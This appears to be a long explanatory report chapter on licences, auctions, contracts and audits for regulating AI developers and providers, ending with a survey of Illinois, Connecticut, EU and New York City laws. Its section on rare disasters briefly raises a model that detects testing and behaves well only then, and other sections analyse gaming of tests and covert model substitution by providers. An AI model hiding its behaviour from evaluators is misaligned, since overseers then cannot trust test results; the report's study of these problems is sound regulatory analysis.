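The theorem, however, treats the evidence as a single draw. With a longer test, the regulator could keep one running e-value for English and another for Spanish, and set the licence at the fee multiplied by the lower of the two. Model A's Spanish e-value averages less than 1, so the lower of the two does as well. With 300 questions in each language, and scoring designed for a model that is right 80% of the time, model A's developer would expect to recover less than 0.1% of its fee. The mixed service would typically earn a few hundred times the fee, before the cap. The longer test can distinguish the mixed service, which is right about 80% of the time in both languages, from a coin toss that picks one of the two models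 for the whole test, which would be right only about 65% of the time in one language. A single answer can't show this difference.

Checklists are therefore less of a problem than the theorem suggests if the regulator can run enough tests and is willing to accept mixtures, but it may not be willing. In one simulation, Singh and colleagues ban three patterns of test results, and a developer mixes all three. A regulator that tests only against the three banned patterns grants the mixture a profitable licence, while one that also tests against their mixtures does not. Singh and colleagues count the first result as a failure. In the chatbot example, Spanish speakers really would get 80% correct answers from the mixed service, so a regulator that cares only about what users receive has little reason to object, although one that wants developers to build better models does have a reason.

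### A licence built from bets

The regulator has to describe how a non-compliant model would behave in order to use a likelihood ratio, as the drug licences do. Singh and colleagues also describe a betting licence that needs only a score whose average shows whether the model complies. In effect, the developer bets its fee on each successive test that its model is better than the requirement.

Suppose a model must handle more than 90% of test cases correctly. A correct result counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and each test multiplies the licence by

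1 + stake × (result − 0.9)

In this invented example, the fee is $1 million, the cap is $20 million and there are 100 tests. The licence starts at the fee. With a stake of 0.5, each success multiplies the licence by 1.05 and each failure multiplies it by 0.55.

| Failures in 100 tests | Licence as a multiple of the fee, before the cap | Permitted earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 131 | $20 million |
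| 1 | 69 | $20 million |
| 3 | 19 | $19 million |
| 5 | 5.2 | $5.2 million |
| 7 | 1.4 | $1.4 million |
| 8 | 0.7 | $0.7 million |
| 10 | 0.2 | $0.2 million |

A model that succeeds exactly 90% of the time has an average multiplier of 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. Before the cap, its licence is therefore worth the fee on average, though it returns more than the fee about one time in five. The cap lowers the average value, and licences for worse models are worth less still. A licence for a model that succeeds 95% of the time earns about $8.3 million on average, although the model still has a 13% chance of failing eight or more tests, in which case the licence loses money.

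The developer chooses the stake before each test and can base it on earlier results. If the model succeeds 99% of the time, the licence grows fastest at a stake of 1, which multiplies the licence by 1.1 after a success and by 0.1 after a failure. If the model breaks the requirement, every bet is unfavourable, so no choice of stake helps the developer.

### Birds on the wrong background

The image experiment tests whether a licence can discourage the use of models that get their answers for the wrong reasons. Singh and colleagues used a standard dataset of bird pictures pasted onto photographs of land or water. In the training pictures, 95% of waterbirds have a water background, so a model can often get the right answer from the background alone.

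One experiment compared two models that classified pictures. The first had ordinary training and often relied on the background, while the second's training concentrated on the kinds of picture it got wrong most often. The regulator counted the ordinary model, random guessing and every mixture of the two as non-compliant. It charged a fee of 15 and capped earnings at 250. It used the first 300 pictures to work out which non-compliant mixture came closest to the model under test. After that, the better model's licence grew to the cap, while the ordinary model's licence never covered its fee. The difference came from pictures with a mismatched background, such as a waterbird on land.

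The experiment made the regulator's job fairly easy. The regulator already knew what a bad model's answers looked like, so the result doesn't show that it would catch a new kind of bad model. The test also used mismatched backgrounds in half of its pictures, compared with 5% of the training pictures. If the test had used 5%, the good model's licence would have grown much more slowly.

The fairness simulation used a betting licence instead. The rule required the rates of favourable decisions for two groups to differ by less than 60 percentage points. This limit is very loose, since a developer could approve 10% of one group and 65% of the other and still comply. A gap can favour either group, so the rule fails the mixture condition. The regulator therefore took one decision from each group and bet on how often the two differed. That frequency is an average, so it satisfies the condition.

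This substitute is slightly stricter than the rule. If the two groups' approval rates are 10% and 60%, the gap is 50 points and the developer complies. But two decisions, one from each group, would differ 58% of the time, so the developer's licence would hardly grow. In the simulation, developers with a 50-point gap could stay out, while those with a gap of 45 points or less entered. The substitute still deterred every developer that broke the rule.

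### Rewarding developers that beat their rivals

A developer whose licence has reached the cap has no further reason to make its model safer. Refrigerator makers stopped at the Energy Star pass mark for a similar reason. In *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) propose making developers compete so that they keep improving safety.

In the proposed scheme, the regulator bans any model below a minimum level of compliance. It then pairs the remaining models at random, and the developer of the more compliant model in each pair receives a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Economists call this an all-pay auction because every developer pays for its safety work whether or not it wins the premium.

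Suppose reaching the minimum costs $50 million, and the values developers place on the premium are spread evenly between zero and $20 million. Without the premium, every developer that enters spends exactly $50 million. Under the paper's formula, the premium leads a developer that values it at v million dollars to spend an extra v²/40 million dollars. That is $10 million for a developer that values the premium at $20 million, $2.5 million for one that values it at $10 million, and $3.3 million on average.

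The premium also attracts more applicants. A developer that values it at $10 million has an even chance of winning it, so spending an extra $2.5 million brings in $5 million on average. The developer would therefore enter even if selling the model were worth only $48 million.

In simulations by Bornstein and colleagues, developers spent over 20% more on compliance than under a plain minimum, and participation was over 15% higher. The gain in participation disappeared when the minimum was so low that nearly every developer could afford it, or so high that almost none could. Spending 20% more on compliance does not necessarily make a model 20% safer.

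The two main assumptions in the analysis are that the regulator and the developers draw their test data from the same source, and that a more compliant model always costs more. The researchers checked the cost assumption with a model that guesses gender from photographs. Collecting more data on a racial minority, which costs money, raised its share of the training data from 5% to 50% and cut a measure of unfairness from 22.6 to 9.4. This is reasonable evidence that the assumption holds for one kind of fairness, but it doesn't show that it holds for safety tests in general.

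If preparing for the test is cheaper than making the model safer, the premium goes to whoever prepares best, and competition could make this gaming of the test worse. Bornstein and colleagues do not settle how the regulator would measure compliance reliably. They suggest that developers could give the regulator access to the model, with audits and the threat of legal action to deter cheating.

Random pairing can also be unfair, because the developer of the second-best model gets nothing if that model is paired with the best one. They propose sharing the premium by rank instead, so that the median developer gets half of it.

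Some of these rewards would not need a new licensing system. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* argues for tax credits for safety research and purchasing incentives for systems that have passed safety checks.

### Which company should the standard apply to?

Often one company builds an AI model and another sells the final service. A travel agency, for example, might add a chatbot that runs on another company's model, and its reputation would suffer if the chatbot gave bad legal advice. In Tsoy's model of one provider and its competing clients, the provider first chooses how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each client over fees. The clients can add their own safety work before they compete for customers.

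The provider may invest too little in safety because it gets only part of the benefit. Suppose extra safety work would cost the provider $8 million and save five clients $2 million each, or $10 million in total. The work is worth doing, but if bargaining gives the provider half of the savings, it receives only $5 million and doesn't do the work. The clients would gain if they jointly paid more, but each one bargains separately.

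Competition has the opposite effect on the clients, which generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Each hopes to cut its own accident costs and take customers from the others.

In Tsoy's model, the effect of a minimum standard depends on which company it applies to. Suppose each client wants a total of 100 units of safety work behind its service, and the provider supplies 30, so the client adds 70. If the regulator makes the provider supply 50, the client cuts its own work to 50 and the total stays at 100. The standard may still save money, because the provider does the work once for all its clients. It raises the total only if it requires more than 100 units from the provider alone, whereas a standard for the final service counts both companies' work, so any requirement above 100 raises the total.

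Higher standards also reduce profits, so strict ones can drive companies away. A client that saves $5 million a year by using AI but must spend $6 million on safety will do without it. If the provider leaves the market, all its clients lose the model at once.

Fines for accidents also increase safety investment and reduce profits. Subsidies increase both, but somebody has to pay for them. In the model, moving some of the clients' existing liability to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider charges its clients more to cover the cost.

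*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a model in which a weak standard can reduce safety if it applies mainly to the companies adapting an AI model for particular uses. Tsoy does not find this effect, and attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simpler cost formula and to its leaving out competition and bargaining between the companies. Neither paper tests its model on real companies, so we can't tell which is closer to the truth. A regulator could allow for both possibilities by setting standards for the provider and its clients together, which Laufer and colleagues find can improve safety.

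### The legal problem of capping earnings

As with drugs, the regulator would need a new legal power to cap earnings and a way to track them. Earnings would be especially hard to track when a company sells several models in one subscription or replaces a model every few months. A cap on earnings also would not constrain a developer that gives its model away.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge further obstacles. Responsibility for harm is split among the companies that supply the data, build the model and put it to use. Countries have different rules, and no certification system for AI models is widely accepted. They mention that, instead of capping earnings, a regulator could impose penalties that depend on the test results, though like other fines, these would be weak against developers that can't pay.

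The entry fee would also burden small developers more than large ones. The regulator has to charge a substantial fee because testing an AI model can be cheap, whereas the expense of a drug trial itself puts off companies with useless drugs. In the betting example, a model that succeeds 95% of the time would typically need only about 420 tests to reach 1,000 times the fee. The theory assumes that developers can earn whatever their licences allow, but a start-up that expects $5 million of revenue won't pay a $10 million fee, however good its model is. Singh and colleagues warn that schemes like theirs could strengthen large incumbents for this reason.

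### Rare disasters

The betting licence works well when failures are common enough to count, but it requires many more tests when the permitted failure rate is very low. If the regulator requires fewer than one serious failure in 10,000 uses, each success multiplies the licence's value by only about 1.0001, even at the highest stake. A perfect model would need about 30,000 consecutive successes to earn 20 times its fee, and a single failure at that stake would reduce the licence's value to zero. If the limit were one in a million, the model would need about three million consecutive successes.

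Even three million random tests could miss the most serious risks. Someone who wants help with a weapon will keep rephrasing the request until the model complies, so the failure rate on ordinary questions is a poor measure of the danger. And if a model can detect that it is being tested, its licence may be expanded because of behaviour it shows only in tests.

The auction doesn't solve this problem, because it needs a reliable compliance score for each model. A regulator worried about rare disasters would have to search for failures deliberately, and could not treat the results as a random sample.

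### Developers that don't know how good their models are

The two aims assume that each developer knows whether its model complies. Drug companies are often unsure about their own products, and AI developers may be too. In the betting example, suppose a developer thinks its model succeeds either 95% or 80% of the time. The better model would earn $8.3 million on average from a $1 million fee, and the worse one almost nothing. Entering is therefore profitable on average if the developer sees at least a 12% chance that it has the better model, so developers could enter many bad models.

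The licence still limits the damage, because a developer whose model succeeds only 80% of the time would almost never earn back the fee. The developer would learn that its model was bad and would have little reason to sell it. This protection is weaker for a model just below the pass mark, which has a reasonable chance of passing by luck.

A developer can also test its model privately before it pays the fee, and the scheme gives it a good reason to. But private tests only help with the kinds of failure the developer thinks to look for.

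## AI services: checking and paying for quality while the model is in use

A test before launch covers only the model that the developer submits. Most customers use AI models through a service running on someone else's computers. The company that runs the service (the provider) could pass the test with an expensive model and later route some requests to a cheaper one. Customers see only the answers, and even a good model gives some bad ones, so a few more bad answers would be weak evidence that the provider had switched models.

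Some resellers already seem to substitute other models for the ones they advertise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official companies don't sell. They checked 24 models at three of these services, and 11 failed a test that compares a model's answers with those of the real one. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. A failed check suggests substitution but doesn't prove it, and the study did not look for substitution at official providers. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a service can change models after passing a check.

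### Paying for a trained model by results

In *Delegated Classification*, Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld (2023) started with a simpler case, in which the client buys a finished model and tests it once. For example, a hospital might pay a company to train a model that decides which patients to admit. The company can save money by labelling less training data, and the hospital can't see how much the company used.

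If the company chooses between careful and cheap training, the contract with the smallest maximum payment is all or nothing. The hospital pays a fixed sum if the test result is at least as likely after careful training as after cheap training. The sum must be at least

extra cost of careful training ÷ (chance of payment after careful training − chance of payment after cheap training)

This is a rearranged form of the investment condition. Saig and colleagues prove that the best contract uses the same cut-off as the best statistical test for telling the two kinds of training apart.

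Suppose careful training costs $50,000 more and raises accuracy from 85% to 90%. With 100 test cases, the hospital should pay about $90,000 if the model gets at least 88 right. With 400 cases, it can distinguish the two models better, so about $57,000 is enough.

The hospital also has to predict how accuracy improves with more data. In experiments with real learning curves, Saig and colleagues found that clients who were too pessimistic got a slightly worse model. If clients were even slightly too optimistic, they set the bar so high that the company's best response was to train on as little data as possible.

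### Two contracts that fail when the client can leave

Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) show in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* that two natural contracts fail because a subscription has no fixed end. They illustrate the problem with two older Anthropic models. The client has paid for Claude Opus 4.1, but the provider is tempted to use the cheaper Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a public set of 50 programming tasks, Opus solved 61% at a cost of $27.03 each, and Sonnet solved 50% at $8.05 each.

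The first contract pays for each solved task. Suppose the client wants only one success, such as a proof of one hard theorem, and then leaves. The provider then collects one payment whichever model it uses. It needs an average of 1.64 attempts with Opus, which cost $44, and two with Sonnet, which cost $16. Raising the payment doesn't help, because it rises equally for both models. With this kind of client, the contract works only if the better model's success rate is higher by at least as large a factor as its cost per attempt. Opus succeeds 1.22 times as often as Sonnet but costs 3.36 times as much per attempt, so the contract fails here.

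The second contract pays the provider only if its record is perfect. When the contract has a fixed length, this is the cheapest way, on average, to motivate the provider. But if the client leaves after the first failure, the record always contains a failure, so the provider is never paid and would lose an average of $69 with Opus and $16 with Sonnet.

A time limit does not solve the problem. Suppose the promised model succeeds 75% of the time and costs the provider $10 a task, while another model succeeds 25% of the time and is free to run. A contract pays $20 if the client stops after one task and it succeeded, or $40 if the client stops after two and both succeeded. If the client fixes the number of tasks in advance, the provider gains nothing by using the free model. But if the client leaves after a first success and otherwise stays for a second task, the provider makes $2.50 on average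 with the promised model and $5 with the free one.

### A payment that works whenever the client leaves

The solution is to pay a fixed sum at the end if the record of successes and failures is at least as likely under the promised model as under the cheap one. For Opus and Sonnet, the client can keep a running score that starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.50 ÷ 0.61 = 0.82, and each failure multiplies it by 0.50 ÷ 0.39 = 1.28. The provider earns the payment if the score is 1 or less when the client leaves, which requires at least about 55.5% of the tasks to succeed.

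The client calculates the size of the payment with the same formula as for a trained model, but has to do so for every possible rule for leaving and use the largest result. Velasevic and colleagues prove that no contract with a smaller maximum payment works for all of those rules, and they give a fast method for finding the amount.

If the client is sure to stay for exactly 25 tasks, using Opus costs the provider $474.50 more than using Sonnet. The provider earns the payment if it solves at least 14 tasks, which it has a 77% chance of doing with Opus and a 35% chance with Sonnet. To make Opus worth the extra cost, the payment must be about $1,129, or an average of $35 per task for a provider that uses Opus. If the contract covered a single task, the client would have to pay $173 for a success, or $105 on average, because one result is such weak evidence of which model produced it.

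A client that is free to leave early has to offer a larger payment. Suppose the promised model succeeds 80% of the time and costs $10 a task, and the cheap one succeeds 20% of the time and costs nothing. A client that always stays for four tasks needs to offer about $51. A client that might leave as soon as the numbers of successes and failures are equal has to offer $56, because that record is just as likely under the cheap model as under the promised one.

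The contract enforces only the investment condition, so the provider may still lose money. In another pair of models from the same paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 72% of the tasks at $9.28 each, and an older Sonnet solved 54% at $7.78. A payment of $8.33 for solving a task is enough to make the newer model the better choice, but the provider then earns only $6 on average per task, less than the $9.28 it spends. The client would have to add a fixed upfront sum to meet the participation condition.

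### The price of protecting honest providers

Under the strictest rule, a provider that uses Opus for all 25 tasks still goes unpaid 23% of the time. The client can relax the rule, but a provider that uses Sonnet benefits even more from this, so the payment has to rise. These figures are again based on the assumption that the client stays for exactly 25 tasks.

| Successes needed | Chance that a provider using Opus goes unpaid | Chance that a provider using Sonnet gets paid | Payment needed |
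|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 23% | 35% | $1,129 |
| 13 | 13% | 50% | $1,284 |
| 11 | 3% | 79% | $2,564 |
| 9 | 0.3% | 95% | about $9,400 |

With the lowest bar, the client pays about $9,300 on average for work that costs the provider $676. The gap is this large partly because the model does not allow fines, so the client can motivate the provider only with rewards.

A client that can leave at any time can instead set a limit on the running score. If it pays whenever the score is 10 or less, Ville's inequality guarantees that an honest provider goes unpaid at most 10% of the time, however the client decides when to leave. Velasevic and colleagues find that stronger protection needs a larger markup over a fixed-length contract, and that the markup grows with the contract's maximum length.

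### When the auditor does not know the models

An outside auditor may know only the success rate that the provider promised. It can use a betting score like the one in the proposed AI licences, but with the direction reversed so that the score rises when the provider does worse than promised. Each task multiplies the score by

1 + stake × (promised rate − result)

where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. With a promised rate of 0.61 and a stake of 0.46, this gives the same multipliers as before, 0.82 and 1.28. Velasevic and colleagues find that stakes close to the ideal one need only a slightly larger payment.

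The auditor can run this check without knowing anything about the cheap model, but whoever sets the payment must know both models' success rates and costs. The published figures come from only 50 tasks, so the sampling error on the 11-point gap between Opus and Sonnet is about 10 points. If the true gap were 5 points, a contract designed for an 11-point gap would leave the provider better off using Sonnet.

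The provider may also have more than one cheaper model. A contract designed to stop the provider from using the older Sonnet instead of Sonnet 4.5 also deterred it from using any other Claude model on the leaderboard. But in an invented example, a contract designed to stop the provider from using one model failed to deter it from using some worse ones.

### Identifying the model from its answers

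An auditor can try to work out which model wrote the answers instead of grading them. This is difficult because honest providers run the same model in different ways. They set different levels of randomness, discourage repetition, or add hidden instructions, all of which change the text.

*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that allows for honest changes of settings. The auditor runs its own copy of the promised model and measures how unlikely each answer would be if that model had written it. An honest change of settings tends to shift all these measurements together, so the auditor adjusts for any common shift and then counts the answers that still look very unlikely. If a provider sends one request in ten to another model, some of that model's answers should stand out.

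One audit takes 200 requests and costs less than $0.16 in fees. Across 26 honest services, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. When 10% of requests went to another model, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It did worst when the substitute was the previous version of the same model, and in one of those settings it never detected the switch, even with 400 requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a test that separates the two kinds of change similarly well, flagging a different model 78% of the time and a small change in randomness 8% of the time.

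If each audit had a 6.9% chance of a false alarm, an honest provider audited monthly would have a 58% chance of at least one in a year. An auditor that plans to test repeatedly needs a running score like the one in the anytime contract, or a second test before it acts on a failure.

### Audit results that expire

A model can also change when nobody is trying to cheat. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had AI models act as a venture capital fund deciding whether to back a start-up and how much to invest. Facchini kept the pitch the same and varied the founder's name and university. The audit ran in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in total.

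Of the four models in the first audit, two had been retired a year later and a third was no longer available through the same service. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its full 2025 name, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. Facchini sent it exactly the same prompts, but its behaviour had changed. The extra investment for founders from elite universities fell from €16,950 to €12,966, and an advantage for founders with French names disappeared. Both results changed much less over the next five weeks than they had between 2025 and September 2026.

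The evidence for this change is that the nine effects Facchini measured, taken together, differed significantly between the two years. No single effect did under the strictest test. Facchini could not identify the cause. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output, but the 2025 data do not record which model actually answered.

Results changed more visibly when a new model replaced an old one. Among founders who got funding, DeepSeek's old model gave elite founders €30,435 more than others, while its successor gave them only €9,403 more. But the gap between the two groups in the chance of getting any funding grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would miss this increase and think the bias had shrunk.

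A provider can even start serving a different model under the same name. On 8 October 2026, Google announced in a list of updates on its website that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A customer who looked only at the answers would not have known about the change.

Companies state notice periods for their main models that range from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral promised six months and then gave three for a model in the study. New York City, by contrast, accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year.

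Facchini therefore argues that a change of model should trigger a new audit, regardless of the audit schedule. Providers would have to announce changes and label every answer with the model version that produced it. Auditors could also test several generations of models for shared biases. All 16 runs in the study favoured elite founders, so a finding that these models have this bias would have held for the whole 13 months, although an estimate of its size would not.

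A regulator would need some randomly timed checks as well as audits triggered by changes. Triggered audits would catch retirements and redirects, but they would probably have missed the change in GPT-4.1, which OpenAI did not announce. Version labels would not always reveal a change either. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 favoured elite founders more strongly in October 2026 than in September under the same version name, though with only one repeat, this could be ordinary variation between runs.

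### How hard to inspect

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models a case in which a company and an auditor each choose how much effort to make. European and Chinese law lets people demand that a company delete their data. If the company has already trained a model on the data, it also has to remove the data's influence from the model, a process called unlearning. Thorough unlearning makes the model less accurate, so the company is tempted to do less.

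The company chooses its shortfall, which is zero if it removes every trace of the data. The auditor chooses how many tests to run. If the company fails even one, it must pay a fine and do the unlearning properly. The chance that every test misses the problem is e^(−tests × shortfall).

The auditor runs the most tests when the shortfall is moderate. Suppose the fine is 20 times the cost of a test. If the shortfall is 0.05 or less, testing does not pay for itself. At 0.1, the best choice is about seven tests, with a 50% chance of catching the company. At 1, three tests are enough for a 95% chance.

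Oddly, the auditor saves money by running fewer tests when fines are high and deletion requests are numerous. Removing more data does more damage to the model, so the company unlearns less thoroughly and becomes easier to catch. Lin and colleagues note that China reduced its audits in 2025 while requests were likely to grow, but there could be many other reasons for that. They also find that raising the fine has less and less effect. In their simulation, the company's behaviour improved little once the fine exceeded about twice the cost of a test.

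They also examine whether the auditor should announce how many tests it will run. Announcing the number is different from announcing the date, which allowed PIP to hide its silicone. An auditor that commits to a number in advance always does better by its own measure, which is the company's compliance plus income from fines, minus the cost of testing. But if it cares enough about the money, it announces fewer tests, and the company unlearns less thoroughly. A regulator that keeps the fines it collects therefore has a reason to tolerate some violations.

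The analysis assumes independent tests, and the simulation used a very small model that recognises handwritten digits, so the numbers are weak evidence about large commercial systems.

### From a paying client to a regulator

The anytime contract's protection for honest providers is the easiest feature for a regulator to adopt. A regulator could keep the same running score and stop checking at any time, and a provider that kept its promise would still face only a limited risk of being wrongly judged to have broken it.

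A regulator normally doesn't pay providers, but it could ask for a deposit. In the 25-task example, the provider would deposit $1,129 and get it back if at least 14 tasks succeeded. This creates the same incentive as the payment, because using Sonnet instead of Opus still reduces the chance of getting the money from 77% to 35%. But an honest provider would lose $265 on average, so it wouldn't take part unless its prices covered that loss as well as its costs.

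The contract also assumes that the client can judge each result. A programmer can see whether code works, but a regulator worried about harm to other people may have no comparable way to judge results. If the cheap model does customers' tasks just as well and differs only in how easily criminals can misuse it, the record of successes is equally likely under both models, so no payment or deposit based on that record can make the provider use the safer one. The regulator would have to score its own safety tests and mix them in with ordinary requests, so that the provider could not use the safer model for the tests alone.

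The test in *API-TAIL* requires a copy of the promised model, so customers and other outsiders can use it only on models with downloadable weights. A regulator with the legal power to obtain the weights could use it on closed models too.

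## Laws and proposals for auditing AI developers

The laws passed so far are simpler than the licences and contracts described above. Illinois requires a yearly audit, Connecticut will offer a certificate that can help a developer in court, and the European Union will keep certain AI systems off the market until they have been assessed.

| Law | Who it covers | Outside check | Who picks and pays the checker | What is at stake |
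|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | Yearly audit from 2028 | The developer | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Similar developers | None required | – | Fines |
| Connecticut pilot | Developers that volunteer | One of up to five approved verifiers, from October 2027 | The developer picks; the law is silent on payment | Evidence in private lawsuits |
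| EU AI Act | Companies selling high-risk AI systems | Mostly self-assessment, with certifiers for some systems | Usually the company | Access to the EU market, and fines |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring tools | Yearly bias audit, enforced since 2023 | Usually the employer | Fines of up to $1,500 per violation |

### Illinois: an audit without a pass mark

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

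From January 2028, such a developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses and reduces the risk of a catastrophe. The act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. A model could contribute to one, for example, by giving expert help to someone making a biological weapon.

An outside auditor must check once a year that the developer is complying. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions.

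Under the act, the developer decides which capabilities count as dangerous and what to do about them. The act sets no pass mark for the model, so the developer largely decides how strict its own test is. An auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a weak framework. The act also fines developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. Publishing the frameworks counters this incentive, because customers and rivals can compare the promises, and a developer has to justify any material change within 30 days.

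The act borrows two rules from company audits. It prohibits the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it prohibits tying the auditor's pay to its findings. But a developer can still replace an auditor it considers too strict, and Illinois neither licenses the auditors nor repeats their work. Those gaps matter if AI auditors respond to incentives as pollution auditors in Gujarat did.

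A developer can also make the auditor work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect trade secrets, but they would make it hard for anyone to check the auditor's work later, as PCAOB inspectors check financial audits by reading the auditors' working papers. Even state officials have a right only to a redacted copy of the report.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A first violation costs at most $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for a developer that just meets the $500 million threshold. If the developer could save $20 million by skipping safety work it had promised, a single fine would not deter it, even if the auditor were certain to report the breach. Fines for several violations could add up to more, and a bad report could also cost the developer customers.

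From January 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the programme's costs before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. This requirement resembles a licence, but it doesn't depend on any safety result, and the fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as versions of one template. Only the Illinois law requires an audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) confirms. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, even if none did. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January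 2027.

### Connecticut: a certificate for use in court

Connecticut's scheme is voluntary. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organisations. Each applicant names the harms it wants to prevent, proposes an acceptable level of risk for each, and explains how it would measure whether AI models meet that level. The pilot runs from October 2027 to March 2031.

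A developer whose model passes can use the certificate as evidence if someone sues it over personal injury or property damage, but only for the specific harm that the verifier checked for. The developer can't use the certificate against the state's attorney general, or in any case where it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required.

The value of the certificate therefore depends on how many lawsuits a developer expects. Suppose it expects to face $10 million of relevant claims a year, and the certificate would lower its chance of losing from 50% to 40%. The certificate is then worth $1 million a year. If safety work costing $800,000 would raise the chance of passing from 60% to 95%, it would add only $350,000 to the certificate's expected value, so the certificate alone would not justify the work. But the developer would still be liable for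 accidents, so it would also save money by causing fewer of them, and those savings could be enough to justify the work.

A developer might also apply to several verifiers until one passes its model. If an unsafe model had a 20% chance of passing at each of five verifiers, and their mistakes were independent, it would have a 67% chance of passing at least one. The pilot's rules do not forbid applying again after a failure, but the EU requires applicants to declare that they have not lodged the same application with another certifier.

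The department can remove a verifier if a model it approved causes the kind of harm it was meant to prevent and the harm exposes a serious weakness in its methods. This gives verifiers a reason to be careful, but the department can act only after the harm has happened and someone has traced it to the model.

The final version of the pilot gives verifiers more freedom than the first. The first version, in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), would have had the department sign an agreement with each verifier setting minimum standards, but lawmakers soon repealed that version. Verifiers will now set those standards themselves, although the department still decides whom to approve. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, after only 15 months, which is too soon to learn much about rare harms.

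### The European Union: assessment before sale

The EU AI Act links assessment to revenue most directly, because a company can't sell a "high-risk" AI system in the EU until it has completed a conformity assessment. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, lending and policing, and those that serve as safety components in products such as medical devices. The model behind a general chatbot doesn't need this assessment in its own right.

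The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in already regulated products. The stated reasons are delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national arrangements for assessment.

Many companies will assess themselves. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out the procedure for each kind of system:

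- For hiring, lending and most other listed uses, the company checks its own system and no certifier takes part.
- For biometric systems, such as face recognition, the company can check its own system if it has fully applied official technical standards. Otherwise it needs a certifier (a notified body, as with medical devices).
- For AI in regulated products, the company follows the existing procedure for that product, which may already require a certifier.

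If a certifier is involved, the company can usually choose which one. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the certifier of a biometric system examines the company's quality system and technical documents, and runs its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the company's. After issuing a certificate, it carries out periodic audits and must assess any change that could affect compliance. Unlike the EU's medical device rules, the annex sets no minimum frequency for these audits and doesn't require surprise visits.

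The 2026 regulation changes who chooses the certifier for a small group of systems, mainly biometric systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The company will apply to the European Commission, which will assign the assessment to a certifier acting on its behalf. The company will still pay the certifier directly, but it won't be able to choose a lenient one. The Commission can also take the work away from a certifier that does it badly. Gujarat's reform was similar, but it also assigned auditors at random and required some of the tests to be repeated.

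The EU's fines are also much larger than those in Illinois. For most breaches, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly revenue (about 11 days' worth), whichever is higher. For systems it supervises, the Commission's AI Office can add fines of up to 5% of average daily revenue for each day that a company resists an inspection or ignores an order.

### What employers did in New York City

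New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. As in Illinois, the law sets no pass mark, so an employer can keep using a tool that does poorly.

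In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits on the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from only 18 employers and the required notices to job applicants from only 13.

The other employers may not have been breaking the law, which covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools fit that description, and outsiders can rarely tell if they are wrong. Publishing a poor result could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, so an employer with a biased tool has more reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

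Enforcement did little to change this. The New York State comptroller reported in December 2025 that New York City's consumer protection agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The Illinois law should be harder to avoid than New York's. Its coverage depends on computing power and revenue, which are easier to check than the role of a hiring tool, and the state will publish a list of the large developers that have filed statements. The EU could have problems similar to New York's, because many companies there will assess their own systems.

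### Regulatory markets

Connecticut's pilot is a small version of an idea that Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The government would set safety outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would check their results and withdraw licences from those that did badly. Unlike the proposal, Connecticut's pilot is voluntary for developers.

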